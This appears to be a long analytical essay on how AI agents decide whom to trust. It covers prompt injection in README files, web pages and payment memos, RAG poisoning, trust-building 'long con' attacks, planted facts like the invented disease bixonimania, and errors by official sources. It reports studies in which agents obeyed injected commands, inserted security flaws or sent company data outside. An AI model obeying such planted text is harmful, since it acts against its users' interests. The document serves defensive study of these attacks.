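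Accuracy and authority are easy to confuse because they often coincide. A developer's instructions to a model are usually both accurate and binding, while spam is neither. A model could therefore do well in much of its training by believing and obeying any text that looks trustworthy. The mistake would become obvious only when a trustworthy page contained a command.

Designers can also create this vulnerability. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a research agent could compute a source's privilege from the publisher's reputation, the author's track record or the number of citations. These are reasonable, if imperfect, guides to whether a claim is true. But in their scheme, privilege determines which instruction the model follows, so a well-cited page could gain more control over the agent.

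If an agent ranks tool results below users, a retrieved page can't overrule the user. But this protects her only when the page's command conflicts with hers. Suppose she asks whether an update is safe, and the page tells the agent to send a copy of its answer to an outside address. She never mentioned outside addresses, so the command doesn't contradict anything she said, and an agent that only resolves conflicts could answer her and also send the copy. Retrieved text therefore needs to have no authority at all, rather than the lowest rank in the hierarchy.

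An injected instruction can also change what the agent believes. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 540 pages of one website instructing AI systems to treat each page as the authority on its subject and distrust every other source. An agent that obeyed would rank the page by the page's own claim to authority.

### The same command in different places

If models gave no authority to any retrieved text, a command's location wouldn't matter. In October 2026, Guo, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Where You Inject Matters*. They built 30 long tasks that involved coding, office work, or tools such as email and banking. They placed commands with 24 harmful goals in 36 kinds of location, such as code files, chat messages, calendar entries and reviews. For each goal, they kept the wording the same and changed only the location. They tested eight agents and counted only the runs in which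 the agent had read the command.

In the coding tasks, the agent running GPT-5.4 obeyed commands in README and TODO files 2.6 times as often as it obeyed the same commands in code or data files. A README introduces a software project and explains how to use it, and a TODO file lists remaining work. The table shows the results for three of the goals.

| Where the command appeared | List every file in a folder | Add code with a security flaw | Delete a system file |
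|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 86% | 79% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 0% |
| The user's own message | 100% | 100% | 66% |

GPT-5.4 apparently gave README files partial authority. It usually followed their commands when these resembled ordinary programming work, but never when they were obviously destructive. The same destructive command succeeded about two-thirds of the time when it came at the end of the user's message.

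A README file may have this effect because it normally contains directions for people working on the project. OpenAI wants a coding assistant to act in line with it when a user requests a new feature, and the user in these tasks had also told the agent to look through the documentation for context. A model that has learned for good reasons to follow README files could easily follow instructions in them that it should ignore.

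In the other results, obedience didn't follow the prestige of the source either. When GPT-4o used tools such as email and banking, it obeyed commands in web pages and reviews 55 to 64 percent of the time and commands in emails 19 to 36 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to commands in shared documents and calendar entries. In one office task, GPT-5.4 obeyed commands in a team's chat 6.9 percent of the time and commands in the team's wiki 4.1 percent of the time, although one might expect the wiki to hold more official information. That difference could be due to chance.

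The study therefore shows that models follow instructions more readily in some places than in others, but not that they do so because they consider those places more accurate. Guo and colleagues call the pattern a "trust region effect" but point out that they measured behavior, not trust. They also compared kinds of location rather than publishers. A direct test of the leak would put the same command on a government page and on an obscure blog.

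The differences between models were even larger than the differences between places.

| Model | Coding | Office work | Email, banking and other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok-4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
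| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 43.6% |

Some newer models almost never obeyed the injected instructions, so the weakness isn't inevitable. But these rates were measured with fixed wording, which an attacker can adapt. Guo and colleagues also trained a language model to write injections against GPT-4o. On 30 test cases, its injections succeeded against GPT-5.4 a third of the time, while three standard ones never did. They didn't report the same test for GPT-5.6 or the Claude models, whose low rates may also depend on the wording.

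When an injection failed, the agent usually continued its task without mentioning it. With tools such as email and banking, GPT-5.4 ignored two thirds of the failed injections and openly rejected the rest. Ignoring the command protects the user from it, but she doesn't learn that somebody has tampered with a page her agent relies on, and the agent may later cite that page as evidence.

### Why a domain's rank says little about the author

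People other than the owner often write the text on a website, as with the opinion pieces on Vísir, and they can include commands in it. A bank is one of the best sources for the amount of an incoming payment, but the sender writes the memo beside it, so anyone who makes a small payment can put text there. Guo and colleagues used such a memo as one of their locations for injected instructions, along with reviews by hotel guests, an advertisement on a restaurant's website, and a column of user comments in a shared spreadsheet.

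Khodayari and colleagues measured how often this happens on the open web. Of the 285 websites with injections in Common Crawl, 179 had them in the operator's own content. On 25, the injections came from people who supplied content such as job advertisements, and on 81, from users who left comments or posts. So someone other than the operator wrote the injection on 37 percent of the sites. Those sites accounted for only 23 percent of the pages, because an operator can add the same line to every page.

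Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common beyond the top 100,000, so a site's popularity is some evidence of how likely it is to contain them. But job boards, shops, web hosts and phone companies had higher rates, even among some of the more popular sites. Job boards and shops publish a lot of text by outsiders, so an agent that trusts the whole site also trusts whoever posts there.

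Even the official section of a site is sometimes unsafe. If an attacker alters the maker's support page, as happened to the company wiki in OpenAI's example, the address, the design and the site's good record won't change.

Identifying the author more precisely would help an agent decide what to believe. It could trust the bank for the amount and treat the memo as a stranger's claim. But even when the agent knows exactly who the author is, that author may have no right to instruct it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied what happens when companies add instructions for AI assistants to their own product descriptions. The company is the rightful author of that text, and the facts about the product stayed the same in these tests. The researchers had GPT-5 advise simulated users in three environments. Compared with neutral text, the instructions raised the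 share of users who chose the company's product by 77, 47 and 34 percentage points on average. Real people might be harder to persuade. Wang and colleagues write that permission to publish content about a product doesn't imply authority to direct the user's agent.

### How a ranking rewards attackers

A published or predictable ranking tells attackers where their text will have the most effect. Let $n$ be the number of agents that read a given place, $q$ the share that obey a command there, $g$ the attacker's gain each time one obeys, and $c$ the cost of getting text into that place. The place is worth

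$$V = nqg - c$$

to the attacker. A source ranking raises $n$ for the places at the top, because agents open them more often. If the ranking also leaks into the instruction hierarchy, it raises $q$ as well, and the two effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents open the maker's website ten times as often as an obscure blog and obey commands there twice as often. Before costs, a place on the maker's site is then worth 20 times as much.

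The maker's site is partly protected because it would be hard to break into, but posting in its customer forum may take little effort. If the agent ranks the whole domain as official, it will trust a forum post as much as the maker's own pages. Moderators can make this attack harder, but only if they notice text that most visitors may be unable to see.

Ranking forum posts separately would reduce the attacker's reward, but some place would still be the best one to attack. If agents never obey retrieved text, $q$ is zero everywhere and injecting instructions isn't worth the effort anywhere. An attacker could still plant a false statement that contains no instruction, so the highest-ranked places would remain attractive targets.

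### Giving no page the right to instruct

The natural defense is a rule that the agent must not follow instructions in retrieved text, however highly the source ranks. The rule also suits current models, because they need only separate the people they work for from everything else, which is much easier than tracking a dozen levels of authority.

The agent can treat each command it reads as a statement of fact, so it takes "Install now" to mean only that the maker recommends installing. If the page includes advice to back up files first, the agent can pass this on because the advice is good and relevant to the woman's question.

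Checking only whether an instruction is relevant to the task would be a weaker rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about a tax credit and mentions a Social Security number. The agent finds a page that recommends checking eligibility through a link, which would send the number to an unknown site. The recommendation is on topic, but the user never agreed to share the number with that site. OpenAI wants the agent to keep looking for legitimate sources.

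A model may still break the rule, so software outside the model should limit the damage. OpenAI proposes that an agent and its user agree on a scope for the task that lists the permitted tools, a time limit and a maximum cost, recorded in a form the platform can enforce. An agent that only has to report on an update doesn't need tools for installing software or sending email. Without those tools, it couldn't do either, even if a page persuaded it to try.

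The agent should also trust a page less after finding an injection in it. If a page contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to hide complaints, it is a worse source on whether complaints exist. The maker may have added the instruction and so may not be candid, or an intruder may have added it, in which case the rest of the page may be false too. The agent should tell the woman what it found and look for the same information elsewhere.

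### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

Users often want an agent to follow instructions that somebody else wrote, such as a project's setup guide, a recipe, or a repair manual. An agent that refused to follow them would be of little use. Under a strict rule that only the user can give instructions, she would have to copy every step into her own message.

The usual solution is for the user to delegate some of her authority to the document, either explicitly, as the employee did with the company wiki, or implicitly. OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that relevant tool outputs can have implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Under the Model Spec, the model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could do serious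 harm. In other cases, it should make its best guess and state its assumptions prominently.

This is compatible with the rule, because the document's authority comes from the user and not from the publisher's reputation. Under OpenAI's guidance, a file of directions for AI agents in the project's own folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the user's downloads, partly because the user is more likely to know what the first file contains and to control it. A random web page deserves no such trust. A colleague's hasty notes could therefore easily have more authority than an excellent encyclopedia.

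The delegation should also cover only what the user meant to delegate. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer gives a shop's assistant a customer's communication preferences, to be used only for style. They include a request to end each reply with a thank-you, which the assistant should honor, and a demand to grant any shipping discount the customer asks for, which it should ignore. Both come from the same text, so giving that text a single level of trust would get one of them wrong.

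Delegation still brings back some of the risk that the rule removed. Agents have a legitimate reason to follow README files, but those files were also where GPT-5.4 obeyed harmful commands most often in the coding tests. It ignored or rejected the crudely destructive commands, but a request to add a small piece of flawed code looks much like the work it was supposed to do. Reviewing each step for obvious danger won't catch that, so the person who asked for the work, or a separate program, has to check the result.

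OpenAI warns that people who have to approve trivial actions may get used to approving everything. The agent should therefore ask only about steps that would be hard to undo or that go beyond the purpose of the document. If the woman asks it to follow the maker's guide to recovering her files, it can search the folders named in the guide without checking with her each time. If another step in the guide is to switch off her security software, the agent should ask her first, even though the guide is on the maker's own site and the step may be necessary.

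## Planted facts and borrowed authority

An agent that never follows instructions on web pages can still do what an attacker wants. Suppose the woman tells her agent to install the update if it is safe, and the agent finds a page falsely reporting that the maker fixed the fault yesterday. The page contains no command, so a filter for injected instructions has nothing to flag. The agent believes the report and installs the update, and she loses her files even though the agent followed only her instructions.

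A planted fact is a false statement placed where agents will retrieve it. An agent can do its job without obeying any orders from web pages, but not without accepting some of the information on them. An attacker can make the agent more likely to accept a planted fact by borrowing the authority of a source that the agent trusts.

### An invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania. Blue light from screens supposedly caused it, and the symptoms were sore eyes and discolored eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and uploaded two papers to a preprint server, a site for research that hasn't been peer reviewed.

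The team made the fraud obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and credits its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The light it calls "blue" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which range from green to red. The abstract also divides fifty participants between two groups, while a table lists fifty in each.

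Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Smithsonian magazine takes these answers from a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*. Some were responses to direct questions about bixonimania, and others to questions about eyelid color and blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that chatbots given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen.

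The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. In their discussion of screen time, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", citing the second preprint.

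When *Nature* tested chatbots again in 2026, ChatGPT called the condition "periorbital melanosis". The journal article uses that term, whereas the preprint uses "periorbital hyperpigmentation", so the article may have influenced the answer. The evidence is weak, because other dermatologists also use "periorbital melanosis".

*Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and adds that the editorial staff no longer trusted the work's accuracy or provenance. The article's authors disagreed. *Nature* published its report on April 7, and three days later the preprint server replaced the second paper with a notice, *Withdrawn*, that calls the content fabricated. Several chatbots then began giving correct answers.

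### Which sign of authority worked

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she linked the disease to a university and a named researcher because AI systems rank both highly, and that she mentioned it in several places to make it seem credible. She didn't expect the preprints to count for much, since anybody can post one.

Some of the chatbots' first answers probably rested on the blog posts alone, because they were already describing the disease in April 2024, and the first preprint didn't appear until April 26 and the second until May 6. The short delay also suggests that the chatbots found the posts by searching the web, since new training data usually takes months to reach a released model. Nobody else had ever used the word "bixonimania", so when people asked about it by name, an authority ranking had no other source to place above the planted text.

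The journal citation is a clearer case of borrowed authority. Osmanovic Thunström believes that it made the models more likely to treat the disease as real, though she reports no test that isolates its effect. The preprint is full of jokes, but the journal article mentions bixonimania in one serious sentence among findings from real patients, so an agent that read only the article would have had little reason for suspicion. Tests of medical misinformation by Omar and colleagues offer similar evidence. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that a senior clinician's endorsement was one of only two framings, out of ten, that made the models in these tests more likely to accept false claims.

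A citation deserves less weight than it seems to carry. Suppose that a share $u$ of authors cite papers without checking them, and that the rest always check and cite only sound papers. Either kind of author might cite a sound paper, but only the careless kind would cite a fabricated one. The citation therefore multiplies the odds that the paper is sound by

$$\frac{P(\text{cited} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{cited} \mid \text{fabricated})} = \frac{1}{u}$$

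If half of authors don't check, the factor is 2, slightly less than the weight of one forum post with a reliability of 0.7.

### Attacks on document stores

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) had already shown in the laboratory that planted texts could control an agent's answers. An attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the store that the system searches. Five texts per question produced the chosen answer 90 percent of the time, even in a store of millions of texts. A store's size offers little protection because the system reads only the few texts that best match the question, and the attacker writes the planted ones to match it. The defenses the researchers tried were insufficient.

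*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a later attack that needs only one text per question and worked better than earlier attacks. Using a single text weakens two possible defenses. It leaves no copies to compare, whereas an agent might notice that five texts share an origin and count them once. A majority vote also doesn't help if the question is so obscure that the store contains no other answer.

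Another approach, used in *RevPRAG* (2024), is to analyze a model's activations for signs that planted text has shaped its answer. *RevPRAG* tests this on existing attack methods, so it's unclear whether the approach would catch something as ordinary as the sentence in *Cureus*.

All these attacks require a way to get text into the store. That is easy on the open web and harder in a collection that an institution has checked. But such checks can fail, as they did when a journal's editors and reviewers missed bixonimania.

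### Trust earned and then exploited

An attacker can also build a record of good advice before exploiting it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Long Con on the Web* with three coding agents in 56 simulated workplaces. Each agent had an ordinary task, such as processing a travel reimbursement, and could consult a website that the researchers controlled. The site first gave five pieces of correct advice that the agent could verify. It then presented a harmful extra step, such as sending company data outside the company, as part of the task. The agent could always complete the task safely without that step.

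The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the company's simulated server recorded the harmful change. Each agent faced each situation up to twice, and the attack needed to work only once. It succeeded in 85.7 percent of workplaces against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, 67.9 percent against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash, and 60.7 percent against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. The best of four rival attacks averaged 32.1 percent.

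The attack depended on combining a real record of correct advice with borrowed authority. Against Codex, it succeeded in 25.0 percent of workplaces with no correct advice beforehand and in 85.7 percent after five pieces. Against ZCode, the rate rose from 37.5 to 67.9 percent. When Xu and colleagues kept all the advice but removed the site's references to official-sounding rules, which the agent couldn't check, the rate against Codex fell to 12.5 percent. When they instead removed the official-looking logos and wording, it fell to 29.0 percent.

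The site's five correct answers were also about the wrong kind of question. Correct answers about how to fill in a form are little evidence of whether company data should leave the company. They are weak evidence of good faith too, because a patient fraudster would also give them.

The final step also shows why separating instructions from facts doesn't solve the problem. In the reimbursement task, the site falsely stated that the company had to send a letter to an outside firm's mailbox. An agent that accepts this as a fact will send the letter to complete its user's task, without thinking that it is obeying the site. Xu and colleagues told the agents that retrieved facts alone could not justify a sensitive action. The attack still succeeded in 21.4 percent of workplaces against ZCode and 8.9 percent against Codex. They approximated this defense with a prompt, so a version trained into the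 model might do better.

Their own defense blocked every attack, and the agents completed every task. Before a sensitive action, the agent checks whether the user or a company rule called for it, whether a safe route would work instead, and whether the company's permission table allows it. The result is encouraging, but it makes the defense look better than it is, because the researchers had built a safe route into every task, which gave the agent grounds to refuse each time. The checks also cover only a list of sensitive actions, and no such list includes telling a patient that she has bixonimania.

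### How a claim loses its "unverified" label

A claim can borrow authority even when no attacker is involved. When one agent passes work to another, it usually passes a summary, which may repeat a claim but leave out the doubt attached to it. Hu (2026) measured the effect in *Silence Is Endorsement* by asking 11 models to approve or refuse actions, 40 of which would be acceptable only with proper authorization. One of these was giving a contractor access to company data. Each request came with a note saying the action was authorized, and Hu varied how the note described that claim.

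| Model approving the actions | Claim marked "unverified" | Claim with no marking | Claim marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four models treated an unmarked claim as if somebody had checked it. Mistral-7B approved everything with a claim attached, so removing the warning could not make it less cautious. The marked version also attributed the claim to another agent, and Hu removed that attribution along with the warning. In a separate test, though, attribution without the word "unverified" did little to restore Qwen2.5-14B's caution.

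Ordinary software produces these unmarked claims by accident. Five models that compressed notes for an agent's memory lost the meaning of the warning in 36 to 90 percent of cases. When Hu ran a whole chain, with one model summarizing, another compressing and a third deciding, the third approved the risky actions 57 to 81 percent of the time. A better summarizer kept the warning's wording 98 percent of the time, but the approval rate was still 43 to 48 percent. Its summaries tended to state first that the action was authorized and add at the end that verification was not available, which made it less clear that the second statement qualified the first.

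Telling the deciding model to require verification helped two of the Qwen models, but it made a smaller one worse and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing a claim's verification status as separate data that every agent must pass on, though he didn't build such a system. Most of the models he tested are small or old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But the loss of information would affect any model, because even a careful one can't see a warning that an earlier agent deleted.

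Hu studied claims about permission, but factual claims can lose their caveats in the same way. The preprint included jokes and a statement that its participants were made up, but the journal article repeated the claim about the disease without the jokes.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

An agent that followed the *Cureus* article's reference and read the preprint would have found the phrase "made-up individuals" within a minute. Checking only that the reference existed would not have revealed the problem, because the preprint existed and the link worked.

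*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in open-access papers. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Many fabricated references pair an invented title with an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper, so software that tests only whether the identifier works will accept them. The agent has to open the source and check that it supports the claim.

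Tracing a claim to its source still won't expose a competent liar. Osmanovic Thunström's team planted jokes because it wanted people to find them, but a malicious author would leave them out. The agent would then find a study with plausible numbers, and would know where the claim came from but not that it was false.

### Signed provenance

Digital signatures, which record who issued or altered a document, would expose some borrowed authority. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a crude fake prescription with placeholder names could sway some medical AI models. A system that required a registered physician's signature would have rejected the prescription. A register of universities would have had no entry for the lead author's employer.

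But a signature from the preprint server would have been valid, since the server correctly recorded what it received and when. The *Cureus* article would also have passed a stricter test, because its authors are real dermatologists at a real medical institute.

Xu and colleagues tried something similar by having agents check the identifiers behind a sensitive action against a trusted register. The attack's success rate fell to 12.5 percent for ZCode and 17.9 percent for Codex. The remaining attacks succeeded because a genuine identifier can be attached to an unauthorized action. Signatures also don't protect against a site that earns its good record honestly and then lies under its own name.

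### Checking against independent sources

The most direct test of a planted fact is whether anyone with independent knowledge of the matter confirms it. NYU Langone describes a study in which corrupting 0.001 percent of a model's training data raised the risk of harmful medical answers. In a simulation, checking the answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established links between diseases, drugs and symptoms, caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. The study concerned corrupted training data, but an agent could check retrieved claims in the same way and would find no entry for bixonimania.

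It would also find no entry for a real disease that doctors first described last month, or for a drug's newly discovered side effect. A missing entry is therefore a reason to look further. A system that treated it as a refutation would reject true discoveries along with made-up ones.

Sources can also look independent when they aren't. By the end of 2024, a search for bixonimania could have returned blog posts, preprints and a journal article, all of which led back to one team in Gothenburg. Software that detects copying by shared wording or mistakes might well have missed the article, because its authors described the disease in their own words. An agent would have done better to search for the causes of pink eyelids than for the disease by name, because that search brings up work by dermatologists who had never heard of bixonimania.

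The agent could check the software update independently by installing it on a spare computer with copies of the woman's files and seeing whether they survive. This could expose a false report that the maker had fixed the fault, no matter who published it. But the spare computer would have to be set up like hers. The Windows update of October 2018 deleted files only for people who had redirected certain folders, so a test on a standard machine would have found nothing wrong.

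## When the official source is wrong

An agent would normally check whether a suspicious claim is a planted fact by looking up what the responsible official body says. This check fails when the official body is wrong. The simplest ranking a designer could write is "official first", under which an agent that finds an official answer gives it and stops looking. This rule applies preemption without the conditions that Grundmann attaches to it.

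### The CDC page on autism and vaccines

Until November 19, 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, stated on its page on autism and vaccines that studies had found no link between the two. The page also displayed the words "Vaccines do not cause autism" in large type and summarized the agency's own research. The agency then replaced it with a version that began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*, "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim". The agency's stated reason was that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism.

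The old headline stayed, with an asterisk. A footnote explained that the department had kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, a physician named Bill Cassidy, had cast the deciding vote to advance Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine advocate, as health secretary after Kennedy promised not to take such statements down. The headline is true, but its presence on the new page is no evidence for it, because the agreement required the department to display it whether or not it was true.

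An agent following an "official first" rule would have told a parent on November 18 that vaccines don't cause autism, and on November 20 that nobody had ruled out a link. The main studies discussed on the revised official page dated from 2002, 2014 and July 2025, so no discovery that week explains the change. An agent that read only search extracts might have given either answer on the same day, depending on whether the extract included the page's headline or the sentence contradicting it.

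The evidence against a link between vaccines and autism is very strong. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* examines the new page's arguments, some of which contain a little truth. Researchers have not tested every infant vaccine separately for a link to autism, although they have tested the suspected causes that several vaccines share, such as aluminum and a mercury-based preservative. The page is also right that the research on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is observational. Researchers compared children who had and hadn't received it, because a randomized trial would mean deliberately leaving some children unprotected against measles.

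No study can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so "not ruled out" would remain literally true after any amount of research. But studies can put an upper limit on an effect's likely size. In a 2019 study of 657,461 Danish children, those who had received the MMR vaccine developed autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who hadn't (95 percent confidence interval, 0.85 to 1.02). That is hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 2 percent. An agent that checked only whether the CDC's new sentence was literally true would have missed that it was misleading.

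On aluminum, the CDC page cited a 2014 study that compared the amount of aluminum in the vaccine schedule with autism cases over time. Such a comparison can't show whether the children who received more aluminum were the ones who developed autism. The July 2025 study used individual records of more than 1.2 million Danish children and found no association. The CDC nevertheless used it to cast doubt, by picking data from two of its 15 supplementary figures and tables. The study's secondary analyses included more than 540 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 27 of these would look significant by chance even if aluminum had no effect, and about half of those would point toward harm.

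The health department defended the new page as a "common-sense update" that reflected transparency and "gold standard science", and repeated the claim that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Many scientists were appalled. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, told CIDRAP News that the agency's scientists had no part in the decision and that she would not trust its information on autism (*After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). Cassidy wrote that any statement that childhood vaccines cause autism is wrong and irresponsible.

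At least one general chatbot seems not to have adopted the new wording. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test in October 2026 by a behavioral economics center at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT said that, on the best available evidence, the measles vaccine does not cause autism. It also cited the CDC for the two recommended doses and their timing. This is a sensible way to use the CDC, which sets its own recommendations but only reports on what causes autism.

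The test is still weak evidence of how chatbots treat the changed page, because Ross gives no counts and does not mention the page. The measles vaccine is also the easiest case, since even the new page stated that reviews had found strong evidence against a link with MMR. A question about the hepatitis B vaccine, which American babies have usually received soon after birth, would be a harder test.

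An agent that repeated "not ruled out" would reach many people who haven't made up their minds. In April 2025, the health research organization KFF asked adults about the claim that MMR vaccines cause autism. Its *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63 percent had heard the claim and fewer than 5 percent thought it definitely true, while most called it "probably true" or "probably false". Psychiatric News' *Autism Misinformation Remains Prevalent* (2026) reports that a survey of 30,288 adults, taken a month or two after the page changed, found that 26.6 percent thought childhood vaccines probably or definitely cause autism. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether the CDC changed anyone's mind.

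### A chatbot limited to government sources

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". It draws on about 29,000 government websites. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a White House design team built it, the General Services Administration operates it, and Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok supply the models. It only answers questions for now, but *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that people should be able to use it to apply for services such as Medicare and passports in 2027.

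Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the government's chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), she reports that it got some right and some wrong, and that its health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs, including the CDC. On launch day, Kennedy said AI can give patients "a second opinion that is much better informed than any doctor". But a parent who doubts the CDC's page and consults a chatbot that relies on it may just get the CDC's opinion again.

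Still, restricting the chatbot to official sources did not make it repeat the president's claims. When Associated Press reporters asked about several of them on the first day, it answered that federal sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 result, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president a third time, and that recent warming is largely due to human emissions (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, asked about President Trump's claim that grocery prices had come way down, and the chatbot gave Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that contradicted the claim.

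These answers were right because a government contains many sources. Statisticians who compile a price index follow a published method whoever is president, and the count of electoral votes is a matter of record. An agent can't use an "official first" rule to choose between the president's statements and those records if the rule ranks them equally. The chatbot also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order aimed at rebranding it the Department of War. To resolve that conflict, an agent must find out who has the power to rename a department.

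The chatbot's answers then began to change.

| Time | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, morning | Have grocery prices fallen sharply? | No, with official price data |
| September 29, during Trump's launch speech | The 2020 election | Refused, as a political question |
| September 29, afternoon | Grocery prices again | Refused |
| September 29, evening | Similar questions | Answered again |
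| September 30, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020? | Refused, as political commentary |
| September 30, a different user | Who won in 2020? | Biden |
| September 30, late afternoon | Who won in 2020? | Biden |

The refusals were also selective. On September 30 the chatbot declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

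Nobody outside the project has established why this happened. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026), David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offers some harmless explanations. A question might be close to the model's limit for political content, so that whether it gets an answer depends on chance. Gemini and Grok might handle the question differently, or some users might see stored answers, which the site can keep for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agrees that chance might be the cause but says the site's restrictions could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

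Nesting's explanations fit with two people getting different answers on the same morning. They fit less well with the first afternoon, when the chatbot began refusing after a morning of answering directly. An edit to the chatbot's instructions would explain that timing better. Such an edit could still have had an ordinary purpose, since the site had said it would not offer campaign or party information.

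An agent that used America.gov as its top source would have gotten the right answer about grocery prices in the morning and a refusal in the afternoon. The price data was still just as reliable, and a refusal isn't evidence for or against a claim, so the agent should have gone directly to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### The WHO and airborne transmission

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air, and advised people to stay at least a meter apart, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces.

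An agent following "official first" would have repeated this advice and left out ventilation. But people could already have reason to doubt that distance and clean hands were enough. On March 10, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, met to rehearse. They had hand sanitizer and avoided hugs and handshakes. Fifty-three became ill, and two died. Newspapers reported the outbreak the day after the WHO's post. Laboratory researchers had also reported in mid-March that the virus could remain infectious in fine airborne particles for at least three hours, though they had produced the particles with a machine.

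The WHO did have reasons for its view. In a scientific brief that same week, it noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigators who trace close contacts will mostly find infections among close contacts. The WHO was also more cautious in the brief than in the post, accepting that the virus might become airborne during some hospital procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe.

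The WHO then changed its position in stages:

- In July 2020, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, to recognize airborne transmission. Days later the WHO acknowledged that it could not rule out such transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms.
- In April 2021, it stated that people could catch the virus by inhaling fine particles, including in poorly ventilated rooms where the particles stay in the air.
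- In December 2021, almost 21 months after the post, it used the word "airborne" in its public explanation of how the virus spreads.

The first mistake was probably an honest one. The evidence in March 2020 was mixed, and the WHO presented one side of it as fact. The long delay is harder to excuse. Part of the dispute was over the word "airborne", which many infection-control specialists reserved for diseases such as measles that spread over long distances. The word also implied that health workers needed high-grade masks, which were scarce. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's departing chief scientist, said in 2022 that the WHO should have acknowledged airborne transmission much earlier.

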